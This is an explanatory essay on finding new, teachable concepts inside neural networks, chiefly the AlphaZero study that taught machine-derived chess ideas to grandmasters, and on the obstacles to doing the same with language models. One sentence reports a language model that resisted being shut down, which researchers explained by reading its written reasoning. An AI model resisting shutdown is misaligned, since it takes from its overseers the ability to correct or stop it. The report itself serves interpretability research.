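# Finding new, learnable concepts inside general-purpose language models

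## What the task is and why it is attempted

Some neural networks now do things that no person can, such as playing chess better than any grandmaster or predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Nobody wrote the rules these networks follow. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers until the results were good, and people cannot simply read what a network learned from those numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the inside of trained networks to explain what they do. Most of this research looks for concepts people already understand, but a smaller line of work looks for concepts that networks use and people lack, and then tries to teach them to people.

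Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) carried out the whole process with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess solely by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they describe extracting chess concepts from the program and teaching them to four grandmasters. They suggest that their methods could be a framework for other systems, but they tested them only on AlphaZero.

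Finding new, learnable concepts is much harder in a general-purpose language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT or Claude. AlphaZero does one thing under fixed rules, its performance can be measured with chess ratings, and it learned without seeing any human games. A language model learned from human writing, so somebody has presumably already written down most of what it represents, and there is no standard measure of performance for much of what it does. It is still an open problem whether anyone can extract new concepts from such a model and teach them to people, as researchers did with AlphaZero.

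### Activations, directions and scores

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, does simple arithmetic on it and passes on a new list. These intermediate lists are the network's activations. They change with every input, unlike the parameters, which stay fixed after training. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that researchers can see every one of these numbers. However, they don't know what the numbers mean.

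Most of the numbers do not have a meaning of their own, though the early hope was that each would. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts how single neurons turned out to respond to several kinds of thing at once. The working assumption today is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular mixture of the numbers. Nanda compares this to a flat map on which the two diagonals each mean something definite, while up–down and left–right mean little. Rotating the map to the right angle makes it readable. A concept vector is the list of numbers that describes one such direction.

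A concept vector gives every input a score. Suppose a layer has only three numbers, and the concept vector is (0.5, 0, 1). One input produces the activations (2, −1, 3). Multiply the two lists position by position and add up the results:

0.5 × 2 + 0 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 4

This operation is the dot product. A second input produces (1, 4, −1), and its score is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5. On this measure, the first input shows the concept more strongly than the second. The zero in the vector means that the middle number has no effect. A score means nothing on its own, since doubling the vector would double every score, so only comparisons between inputs are meaningful. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of three, but the arithmetic is the same.

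The method assumes that networks store concepts as linear directions. Schut and colleagues call this assumption strong, but defend it on the grounds that simple linear methods have recovered a wide range of concepts from many networks. They accept that they may miss concepts that a network stores in some other way. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the linear pattern is common and very useful as a rule of thumb, though probably not universal. As an example, he cited a study he supervised, which found a single direction that governs whether a chat model declines a request.

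A layer represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular, and a high score on one direction also affects the scores on nearby ones. The direction a researcher finds is also only a noisy approximation of the true one. Most of the evidence for linear methods concerns concepts that people could already name, so it is only indirect evidence that these methods will find unfamiliar ones. This is one reason the chess result matters.

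One recurring tool in this work is the probe, a simple statistical model, often a linear regression, that detects a concept in a network's activations. Researchers fit it to activations from labelled examples, then apply it to new ones. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) used probes to show that many human chess concepts can be read from AlphaZero's activations. Probes take little compute and often work very well, but people supply the labels, so a probe can only confirm that a network represents concepts people have already thought of.

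Steering means adding a concept vector to a model's activations while it runs and watching how the output changes. It gives some evidence that a direction affects what the model does, whereas a probe shows only that the direction correlates with a concept. In the best-known demonstration, "Golden Gate Claude", Anthropic's researchers amplified a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then listed the bridge among the ingredients for spaghetti and meatballs.

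Automated interpretability uses AI models instead of human annotators to describe and test the internal parts of a network. In a typical task, an AI model is given the passages that most strongly activate one part and writes a sentence describing what they have in common. Automation is necessary for large models because they yield more candidate directions than people could inspect by hand.

### What counts as a concept, and new to whom

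Schut and colleagues define a concept as "a unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps whoever has it to solve a task, and it is a unit because it is minimal, with irrelevant information removed. In their example, a person who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to recognise birds. They test whether something meets the definition by checking whether passing it to another agent helps that agent with the task.

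The definition by transfer allows for concepts that people do not yet understand. Some researchers instead treat a concept as a high-level feature that humans understand, which would be useless here because it excludes such concepts in advance. The drawback of the definition by transfer is that something a network relies on does not count as a concept if nobody manages to pass it on.

The search is for concepts that a machine represents but humans do not. A 2022 work by Been Kim, a co-author of the chess study, introduced the picture of two sets, M for what a machine represents and H for what humans represent. The overlap, M∩H, is what both represent, H−M is what only humans represent, and M−H is what only the machine represents. The human chess concepts that probes find in AlphaZero are in the overlap. Schut and colleagues think most interpretability research is also there, but their own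 target is M−H. The usual example of M−H is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, an exceptionally strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

Superhuman performance does not prove that M−H contains anything worth teaching. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of such performance: computing power, new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. People cannot learn from the first, because they cannot learn to examine as many positions as a computer. Schut and colleagues therefore set it aside and call the other two "superhuman knowledge".

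That grouping is generous, which matters when judging claims of novelty. Nanda found that a small network that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, used Fourier transforms, which he had not expected. Fourier transforms are two centuries old, so only their use there was surprising. Much of what came out of AlphaZero is new in a similar sense. The concepts often combine known chess ideas and apply them in ways that depart from traditional principles, according to the paper that reports them.

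Human knowledge (H) also has no clear boundary. Chess has a long written record and an agreed ranking of players, so researchers could compare AlphaZero's games with those of grandmasters. In most fields, someone first has to decide whose knowledge counts, because an idea that is new to students may be familiar to their professors. In practice, a novel concept therefore has to be defined relative to a stated group of people, as one that a model uses and the group does not have. Researchers can test whether a concept is new to a panel of cardiologists, for example, but not whether it is new to all of humanity.

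### The steps in order

For a general-purpose language model, the full chain looks like this:

1. Choose a domain in which the model is strong and in which someone can check whether a new idea is any good.
2. Produce candidates, that is, directions that may stand for concepts. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.
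3. Describe the candidates by machine, and throw out those that are noise or plainly familiar.
4. Test whether the remaining ones are new to the stated group.
5. Put the survivors into words, possibly in dialogue with the model itself.
6. Teach them to a weaker model and then to people, and measure the results on cases the learners have not seen.

The experts come last because their time is harder to get than machine tests are to run. Schut and colleagues worked in much the same order, filtering their concepts for teachability and novelty before showing them to grandmasters. They skipped the fifth step almost entirely. They showed the players prototypes, which are positions chosen to exemplify a concept, and relied on the players to see the pattern. They say other domains may need new language.

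A long chain of steps also makes failure hard to diagnose. If people learn nothing at the end, the concept may be worthless, the wording may be poor, or the direction may never have represented a concept. Each step therefore needs its own check.

### Why people attempt it

The oldest argument is about safety. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, 2019) sets out the case for using machine learning as a microscope, to learn about the world without building systems that act in it. Olah, a founder of modern interpretability research, was at OpenAI at the time. The post is Hubinger's interpretation of his views, though Olah replied that it was largely accurate. The name "microscope AI" comes from Nick Cammarata.

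Developers normally train a model and then deploy it, so everyone who depends on it has to trust its outputs. When researchers use a model as a microscope, they train it, study what it has learned, and leave the acting to people who now understand the reasons. Whether a model is a microscope depends on how people use it after training. This is a weakness of the plan, because the model has to be trained anyway, and a developer who owns a capable model has strong commercial reasons to deploy it as well. The plan also assumes that people can understand what they find. Olah guessed that AlphaGo must contain abstractions Go players lack, and hoped that people could understand them with effort, but he called this speculation. The chess study is the closest thing to a test of it so far, though in a similar game rather than Go itself.

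Sharkey and colleagues use the same term for a scientific purpose. They argue that if an AI system outperforms the tools humans have designed in some field, it probably represents something about the world that humans do not know, and researchers could learn it by studying the representation. For example, they ask what researchers could learn about protein folding from a model that predicts protein structure. As noted above, better results can also come from more computation, which weakens the inference. But they do cite supporting cases besides the chess study. A network trained on mugshots and judges' decisions revealed how facial features affect rulings, and another network pointed to previously unknown features of cell shape that predict protein expression in immune cells.

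These are narrow models, each trained on one kind of data. The language model on the list turned psychology articles into a causal graph, from which the researchers drew hypotheses, so they used the model's output rather than reading its activations. According to the review, most scientists cannot do this work at present, because few have both the skill in machine learning and interpretability and the domain knowledge to recognise a significant new pattern.

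Another motive is to help people keep up with AI. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev, Kim and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the chess study, describes its vision as "a world where human agency and capability do not come second". In its medical example, a system that diagnoses cancer better than doctors is already useful, but if doctors could also learn the rationale behind its decisions, they could combine it with their own ability to generalise. On this view, people should keep improving instead of handing over the tasks at which they have fallen behind. The argument does not require AI to be dangerous, but it does assume that people can learn the new concepts. The chess study tested this with four of the world's strongest players, who were more likely than most people to succeed.

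Nanda's assessment is the most useful corrective, since he admires the result. In the 80,000 Hours interview he named it as one of his two favourite successes in interpretability. He also said that it was the only example he knew of anyone drawing superhuman knowledge out of an AI system, that it had been "a big pain", and that "chess is easier in many ways". He did not say which ways, and he made no prediction about repeating the feat with a language model. His point was that it could have proved impossible and did not. (Nanda is also an author of the *Open Problems* review, and McGrath worked on both the review and the chess study, so the enthusiasm comes from a fairly small circle.)

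In the same interview, Nanda says he has given up hope of understanding a large language model completely and expects only partial, noisy lists of its concepts. Such a list may be enough for this task, since a single new concept would be worth having on its own. He also thinks that interpretability researchers fool themselves easily. A second paper corrected his own account of how small networks perform one mathematical task, and a third paper then corrected both.

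He recommends trying the simplest method first. When his team wanted to know why a language model had resisted being shut down, they read its written reasoning and varied the instructions. This explained the behaviour so well that they never looked at the activations. Schut and colleagues could not question AlphaZero, but researchers can question a language model, so any method for finding new concepts in its activations has to do better than asking it.

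## How concepts were taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

AlphaZero was not trained to play like a person, but much of what it learned resembles human chess knowledge. Besides fitting probes, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* used non-negative matrix factorisation, which needs no labels, to split activations into a small number of parts that add up to the original. People could make sense of several of these parts. The paper also tracked how the network changed during training. AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly at about the same time as many human concepts became readable from its activations, so it may have acquired much of its chess knowledge in one critical period.

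These results made a teaching study plausible. If AlphaZero had become strong in a way that didn't resemble human chess at all, grandmasters would have had nothing to connect a new idea to. But probes need labelled examples, so Schut and colleagues had to develop a method for finding a concept vector without specifying in advance what it represented.

### Narrowing the search

To decide which layers of AlphaZero's network to examine, Schut and colleagues first ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. They collected the activations in two tables, one for each set of games, with one row per position. For each table they computed the rank, which is the number of independent directions needed to produce all the rows. A row that is the sum of two others, for example, does not raise the rank. They treat the rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts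 in a set of games.

In layer 19, the last layer in the main part of the network, positions from AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269 and those from human games had a rank of 7,857. In layer 23, which belongs to the part that proposes moves, the ranks were 6,771 and 6,544. The researchers also checked two smaller layers in between and found almost no difference. They ruled out longer games and more varied positions as the explanation for AlphaZero's higher rank, because the raw positions from its games had a slightly lower rank than those from human games (728 against 730). They used 17,184 positions, more than the 16,384 dimensions of the largest layers, so that the sample size would not limit the rank.

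The gaps are modest, about 5% in layer 19 and 3.5% in layer 23. Rank is also a crude measure, because any independent direction raises it, even one with no effect on play. The result gave the researchers a reason to look in these two layers, but it is weak evidence of how many new concepts the layers contain.

They also narrowed down the positions by comparing two very strong versions of AlphaZero and keeping only the positions from its games in which the two disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart in Elo, the chess rating system, so the stronger one should score about 61% of the available points against the other under the standard Elo formula. Whatever explains the disagreement is probably something that AlphaZero learned late in training. This favours complex concepts, though a concept can be complex and still be familiar to grandmasters.

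### Extracting a vector from rejected lines of play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move (the policy) and an estimate of how the game will end (the value). The search uses these outputs to build a tree of possible moves and replies. In *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the chess work, Schut (2025) compares the two parts to how a person picks out a few promising moves and then calculates where each one leads.

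AlphaZero's search tree records how often the search visited each line of play and the value it assigned to the result. For any position, researchers can compare the line AlphaZero chose with lines it explored but ranked lower. This comparison replaces human labels, but it requires a search tree, which language models do not normally produce.

The concepts that Schut and colleagues looked for are "dynamic", meaning that they show up over a sequence of positions and motivate a plan. They used static concepts, which are visible in a single position, only to check the method against concepts that people had already labelled. They distinguish three reasons why AlphaZero might choose one line over another:

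- The chosen line increases some concept, such as the activity of the pieces.
- The chosen line avoids something, such as the loss of a piece.
- The two lines are about equally good, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

They discarded the arbitrary cases by ignoring pairs of lines with similar values and visit counts.

For the remaining pairs, they looked for a vector that scores the chosen line at least as high as the rejected line at every step. Write v for the vector, z⁺ₜ for the activations at step t of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ for the activations at step t of the rejected line. The problem is then:

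minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t up to T

The dot is the dot product from the previous section, and T is the length of the line. The term ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers in v. Minimising it pushes most of those numbers to zero, which is how the researchers keep the concept minimal. When the chosen line avoids something, they reverse the inequality. If a concept matters only to the player making the plan, they apply the inequality at every second step.

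Suppose a layer has three numbers and each line has two steps. At the first step, the chosen line has activations (3, 4, 1) and the rejected line has (2, 2, 2). At the second step, the chosen line has (1, 5, 3) and the rejected line has (2, 3, 2). The first number is higher in the chosen line only at the first step, and the third only at the second step, so neither can account for the choice by itself. Only the second number is higher in the chosen line at both steps.

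Suppose the chosen line must outscore the other line by at least 1 at each step. The vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) meets this requirement, and its absolute values add up to 1.5. The vector (0, 0.5, 0) also meets it, with scores of 2 against 1 at the first step and 2.5 against 1.5 at the second, but its absolute values add up to only 0.5. No vector that meets the requirement has a smaller sum, so this is the solution.

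The winning margin of 1 is an addition to the published formula. As printed, the formula has a trivial solution, because a vector of zeros gives every position a score of 0, satisfies every inequality and has the smallest possible sum. Anyone reproducing the method has to exclude this solution, and adding a margin is the usual way to do it.

Many vectors can fit a single pair of lines, so the researchers compared the chosen line with several rejected lines that branch off at different depths of the search, from the starting position up to five steps before the end. More comparisons leave fewer vectors that fit, which reduces noise and makes it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

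Even so, many different vectors will satisfy all the inequalities. A line of 20 steps compared with 15 rejected lines would give roughly 300 inequalities, while a vector in layer 19 has 16,384 numbers. The preference for sparsity picks one of the possible vectors, but that vector may not represent anything beyond the position it came from. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that many of their candidates apply to only one position and that others represent known concepts.

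A vector could also mix ideas that usually occur together in chess, and a researcher who doesn't know what the vector stands for would have trouble noticing. In the thesis's experiments on image networks, Schut varied how often red objects in the training images were also triangles. The more often they were, the more the vectors for "red" and "triangle" overlapped.

### Testing the candidates on a weaker network

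Schut and colleagues used two filters to select useful candidates, and the stricter one tested whether a candidate could be taught. For each vector, they searched a collection of positions for prototypes, which are positions where the vector scores AlphaZero's chosen line at least as high as a rejected line at every step. A large enough collection will probably contain a few prototypes for almost any vector, so finding them proves little unless studying them helps.

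The student in this test was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. A completely untrained network would have been no use, because it would have had to learn chess from a handful of positions. But the student also had to be ignorant of the concept. The researchers measured this by comparing its preferred move with the preferred move of the finished version, which served as the teacher:

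overlap = positions where student and teacher prefer the same move ÷ all positions tested

They used the latest saved version that agreed with the teacher on fewer than one in five of the concept's positions (an overlap below 0.2) as the student. They split the prototypes randomly into training and test sets, then adjusted the student on the training set to bring its move probabilities closer to the teacher's. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities. Finally, they measured the overlap on the test set, which the student had not seen.

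For comparison, the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students also saw the teacher's preferred moves, which separates the benefit of the prototypes from that of having a strong teacher. The students trained on prototypes improved considerably more. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student did as well on the concept's positions as AlphaZero had only after 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

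This properly controlled comparison is good evidence that the surviving vectors pick out something useful. But students trained on prototypes also outperformed students trained on random positions when both were tested on random positions. Prototypes therefore seem to be better practice material in general, and some of the improvement may reflect broader chess skill rather than the single unit of knowledge that a concept is defined to be.

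The test removed 97.6% of the candidates. The paper links this figure to the rule for choosing a student, so it seems that a candidate could fail either because the teaching did not work or because every saved version had already learned too much of the concept to serve as the student. The figure mostly shows how many candidates the extraction step produces for each one worth keeping, not what share of AlphaZero's ideas are unteachable.

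### Comparing the candidates with human games

The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues wanted a less subjective test than asking experts whether each concept was new. Almost any complex chess idea is related to a known one, such as giving up material for a long-term advantage. Describing an idea in words also makes it sound familiar, since existing words refer to existing ideas. Their method also does not produce descriptions that an expert could judge.

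They relied instead on the two tables of activations, one from AlphaZero's games and one from human games. A standard technique called singular value decomposition extracts from each table a set of perpendicular directions that together describe its contents. The researchers then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the human directions, and again from the AlphaZero directions. If uʰ stands for the human directions and uᵃ for the AlphaZero directions, the novelty score is:

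novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢʰ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢᵃ‖²

Each term is the squared error left after linear regression fits the coefficients (β or γ), and both sums use the same number of directions, k. A positive score means that directions from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the vector with less error than directions from human games do.

When k is 1, a human direction of (1, 0, 0) contributes nothing towards the vector (0, 0.5, 0) from the earlier example, so the error is 0.5² = 0.25. For an AlphaZero direction of (0, 0.8, 0.6), the best coefficient is 0.4, which gives (0, 0.32, 0.24) and an error of 0.18² + 0.24² = 0.09. The novelty score is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so the vector passes.

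The choice of k affects the result, because using every available direction would have favoured AlphaZero's games, which have a higher rank. The researchers therefore tried a range of values and kept a candidate only if the AlphaZero directions gave the smaller error at every value. This removed 27.1% of the candidates that had passed the teaching test. Together, the two filters kept about 1.75% of the original candidates (2.4% × 72.9%).

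The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. Both tables come from AlphaZero's network, so the score measures whether a direction is more typical of positions in AlphaZero's games than of positions in human games, not whether grandmasters know the idea. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get to use it because strong opponents prevent it. The filter also sets no minimum size for the difference, and nearly three quarters of the candidates that reached it passed. Better evidence of novelty came later, when grandmasters failed to find most of the moves.

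### Teaching the grandmasters

The four participants were all current or former world champions, in the top 0.004% of internationally ranked players. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because they expected that only people already at the frontier of chess could learn new chess knowledge. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn best when working on things they can do with help but not yet alone.

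The study had three phases:

1. Each player solved a set of puzzles based on prototypes, with no help. This gave a baseline.
2. The player saw the same puzzles again, this time with the lines that AlphaZero had calculated.
3. The player solved new puzzles based on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and third phases at random, and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. They also gave no explanations, partly because a bad explanation could have made a good concept look unteachable. Chess coaches often teach in a similar way, setting puzzles on one theme until the student sees the pattern.

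Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each of the three phases. That made 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but only 24 to 32 different positions, because the second phase repeated the first. No two players had the same set of concepts. The researchers did not know which concepts people could learn, so they chose to try 13 once each rather than a few several times.

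All four players improved:

| Player | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6 |
| All (arithmetic) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) | +21 |

The published table gives the fourth player's final score as 7 out of 15. The 15 is probably a misprint for 16, because the table also gives a 6% improvement, which fits 7 out of 16. The discrepancy makes little difference to the total.

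At the start, some of the best players in the world found AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time, even though they knew they were solving puzzles and had time to think. They called the ideas "clever" and "something new", and one mentioned a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". Even if one doubts the novelty score, the players' low scores and comments suggest that the prototypes contain ideas that do not come naturally to grandmasters.

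### A concept that one player learned

In the paper's most detailed example, a grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before teaching and two of the four afterwards. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural move that develops a piece and helps to control the centre. AlphaZero chose g5, two squares further along the same diagonal. Black then attacks the bishop by moving a pawn to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen.

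It looks like a wasted move, but the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king more exposed. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop, which together count as six. White gets no immediate attack in return and just keeps developing pieces. According to AlphaZero's analysis, White is better at the end of this line, but would be losing if Black's pawn had not moved to h6.

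In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero moves its queen to d2. The move protects a pawn and keeps a black knight from reaching a good square. It also prepares to sacrifice a pawn on b4, close to White's king. Players normally avoid opening lines near their own king, but here the sacrifice gains space while Black is badly placed to respond. The grandmaster found neither move in the first phase. After seeing AlphaZero's line, they called the queen move useful and the plan behind it "not natural".

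The concept that the two puzzles share is hard to describe. Schut and colleagues suggest that it uses tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, and that it often involves improving the position of the pieces, but they warn that this description may be incomplete. Each element is familiar to strong players, but the way AlphaZero combined them surprised the grandmaster.

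To learn more about what the vector represents, the researchers built a graph linking the new concepts to chess concepts that people had already labelled. The links depend on how strongly two concepts are related and how often they occur together. This concept had positive links to White's space, which fits the b4 plan, and to recapturing pieces. The links show how the concept relates to known ideas, but not how it differs from them.

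Another prototype shows a similar difference in habits. White has a queen and rooks near Black's weakened king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to c1 and starts regrouping on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and takes pressure off the black king, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. The researchers think people learn to associate certain kinds of position with certain plans, and that AlphaZero has formed different associations. It seems to place less weight on material, and it switches more readily between the two sides of the board.

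The players' scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. With only four puzzles before the teaching and four after, it is hard to tell whether a score failed to rise because people cannot learn the concept or because the second set of puzzles happened to be harder. The five failures therefore do not show which of AlphaZero's ideas humans cannot learn, and a rise of one puzzle is equally weak evidence that a player learned something.

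### How strong the evidence is

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and describe it as statistically significant. The average matches the 11 extra puzzles divided by 13 concepts, but the standard error is lower than the usual formula allows. Each change is a whole number, and the paper states how many concepts went up, down or stayed level. Any set of changes that fits these facts has a standard error of at least about 0.32. The printed figure may come from a different calculation.

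With a standard error of 0.12, the gain would be seven standard errors above zero, making chance a very unlikely explanation. With 0.32, it is fewer than three standard errors above zero, and any wider spread of changes would reduce that further. A cruder test uses only the direction of each change. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time.

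The pooled score rose from 25% to 46%, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 39 percentage points. That interval is too narrow because it treats every puzzle as independent, when the same four people solved them all. Nearly half of the net gain came from the first player, who started at zero. The other three went from 13 out of 40 to 19 out of 40, a difference that chance alone could plausibly produce. The data favour a real improvement, but its size is very uncertain.

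Even if the improvement was real, the study had no control group of human players to show what caused it. The players might have improved after studying any set of AlphaZero's moves, because they learned to expect quiet and counterintuitive ones. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level routinely look for unusual ideas, so a reminder to do so should affect them less than it would affect weaker players. That is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it. The experiment with the weaker network did have a control group of student networks trained on random positions. A similar group of human players would have shown whether the choice of concept mattered, although world champions are hard to recruit.

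The players solved different puzzles before and after teaching, so they could not rely on remembering the answers. Because the puzzles were assigned at random, neither set should be harder on average. But with so few puzzles, one set can easily be harder by chance, and since each player was taught different concepts, there is no second player whose results could reveal this. The researchers list puzzle difficulty and overthinking by the players among the factors that may have influenced the scores.

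Scoring by agreement with AlphaZero is easier to defend in chess than in almost any other field, because AlphaZero is far stronger than any human and its preferred move is usually a good one. When setting up the extraction, the researchers also excluded cases in which the search rated two lines about equally, which should reduce the number of puzzles with several good answers. Still, the scores measure how well players predict AlphaZero, and nobody tested whether the players went on to win more games. Schut and colleagues' own comparison of AlphaZero with human players suggests that better prediction might not lead to more wins. AlphaZero plays the best move in theory, whereas people play against opponents who get tired, run short of time and have weaknesses to exploit, so a plan that requires twenty accurate moves may be correct but still a poor choice for a person.

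The hardest objection to answer is that nobody could say what the concepts were. This does not matter under Schut and colleagues' definition, which only requires a concept to help another agent with a task. People, especially chess players, also learn many things from examples without being able to put them into words. But without a description, it is difficult to show that a player learned a particular concept. Schut and colleagues never checked whether training on one concept helped more with that concept than with others. If it helped equally with all of them, the players would have learned something about AlphaZero's style rather than individual concepts, which is still worth knowing.

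Schut and colleagues call their study of the grandmasters "preliminary" and its outcome a proof of concept, and they say that a larger study would be needed to draw statistical conclusions. The machine tests are more reliable because they used many more positions and included a comparison group. The grandmasters' results add some evidence that people can learn from the same material, but it is weaker than the claim that all four improved suggests.

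Other researchers can check only part of this work. The prototypes from the human study are public, so any strong player can try them, but AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary, and the individual answers are private to protect the players. The most practical way to replicate the study is probably to use Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaZero that still competes at the highest level of computer chess. Its network and search are of the same general kind, so other groups could repeat the extraction and the machine tests on it, then recruit a larger group of players who are not world champions.

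## What changes with a language model, and which domain to choose

Leela Chess Zero can stand in for AlphaZero because it is the same kind of program playing the same game. A general-purpose language model lacks most of what the chess study relied on.

### What chess supplied

| What chess supplied | What a general model has instead | What the absence breaks |
|---|---|---|
| One objective, winning the game | Training to predict the next word, then further training on many tasks | Nobody can say in general what a concept should help with |
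| A search tree with rejected lines of play and their values | An answer, with no record of the alternatives | The comparison that produced concept vectors without human labels |
| A strength rating that covers people and machines | Separate scores on separate benchmarks | The proof that the model is better than people, and a ranking of its versions |
| Training free of human data | Training on text that people wrote | The presumption that an unfamiliar idea came from the machine |
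| An archive of games by strong players | No record of everything a group of people knows | The comparison that filtered concepts for novelty |

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because ground truth is much easier to validate there than in science or medicine. Working in one narrow domain restores some of this advantage for a language model. If a computer can check the answers, the model has a clear objective again, and researchers can score people and machines on the same problems. They can also find rough substitutes for the search tree and the archive. But whatever the domain, the model learned from human writing, so it is unclear whether it can contain anything new.

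### The argument that human text contains only human knowledge

A sceptic could say that the search is hopeless because M−H is empty. A language model learned from text that people wrote, and whoever wrote a passage presumably understood it, so each thing the model has learned would already be known to at least one person.

This reasoning holds for single passages but not for a whole collection. Suppose 10,000 doctors each write up one patient, and patients with a certain rash tend to develop heart trouble years later. Each doctor understands what they wrote, but none has seen enough cases to notice the link. A network trained on all the notes could learn it.

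An early experiment showed that language models predict human text better than people do. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people do the task that language models train on. The participants read web text and guessed each token (a word or part of a word) before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and averaged 29% correct. GPT-3 scored 56% on the same kind of text, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who made more than 500 guesses each still scored between 26% and 32%.

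The players were at a disadvantage because they had not studied how the models split words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They also point out that guessing the next token sometimes takes very broad knowledge, perhaps more than a person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the same doubt about the result. A model that has stored the names of thousands of minor footballers will be good at completing match reports, but it needs no new concept to do so. The experiment shows that a model can predict human text better than people can, but not that it uses concepts people lack.

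The sceptic's other premise, that a model learns only from human text, is no longer true of many models. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) describes how the best open-source theorem provers now generate and check much of their own training data. This kind of training resembles AlphaZero's self-play because it reinforces an odd method if it works, whether or not a person would have thought of it. However, the model starts from human text, so it is most likely to try human methods first. It also has no equivalent of AlphaZero's opponent, which improved at the same pace as the player.

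Zeng and colleagues' own experiment supports the sceptic. They tested whether a model could arrive at the number zero unaided. They trained networks on 10,000 sums such as 1 + 1 − 2 + 4 = 4, leaving out every sum that contained the number zero or came to zero. The digit 0 still appeared in answers such as 10, so the networks could write it. The main model had the size and design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and had first learned English from web text. The researchers had converted most numbers in that text into words and removed passages with mathematical symbols.

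None of the networks learned to handle zero without examples of it, although they mastered the other sums. After training on 64 sums involving zero, less than 1% of the training data, the model that had learned English solved more than 60% of the test problems. With 1,024 such sums, it solved more than 90%. A model that had not learned English needed about twice as many examples to do equally well. This suggests that language helps a network learn a new concept from examples but does not let it invent one.

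The evidence is weaker than it first appears, though. When the researchers held out other digits, the model did better on those in the middle of the range, but did badly on nine, as it had on zero. They suggest that a digit at either end has fewer neighbours to generalise from. They also tested two models with a billion parameters each, whose ordinary training had included arithmetic, using unfamiliar symbols for the digits. These models failed too. Their training had almost certainly included zero many times, so the test may measure whether a model can work out what a new symbol stands for, rather than whether it can form the concept. All the models were tiny by current standards, and they had to answer without any written reasoning.

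Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, cites the experiment and concludes that we don't yet know whether language models can form new abstractions or only combine those they inherited. Aenugu theorizes that people invent abstractions because they have to. They can keep only a few things in mind and they get bored, so when a calculation becomes unbearable, somebody looks for a better method. John Napier, for example, complained about the tedium of long multiplications when he introduced logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. A machine that doesn't get bored can continue multiplying without looking for a better method.

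Aenugu accepts that nobody has established a causal link between boredom and invention. Networks have limits too, since they must fit everything they learn into a fixed number of parameters. But if the theory is even partly right, a model could be far better than people at something and still contain nothing they could learn from. The sceptic's argument doesn't show that new concepts are impossible, but there are reasons to expect few. The best place to look is in models that reinforcement learning has made better than people at problems with checkable answers.

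### Memory, computation or a missing concept

When Schut and colleagues listed possible sources of superhuman performance, they did not need a category for knowledge that people have collectively but that is hard for one person to hold, because AlphaZero was not trained on text. For a language model, it is more useful to distinguish between wider memory, more computation, and a concept that people lack. A new way of reasoning counts as a concept if someone can teach it.

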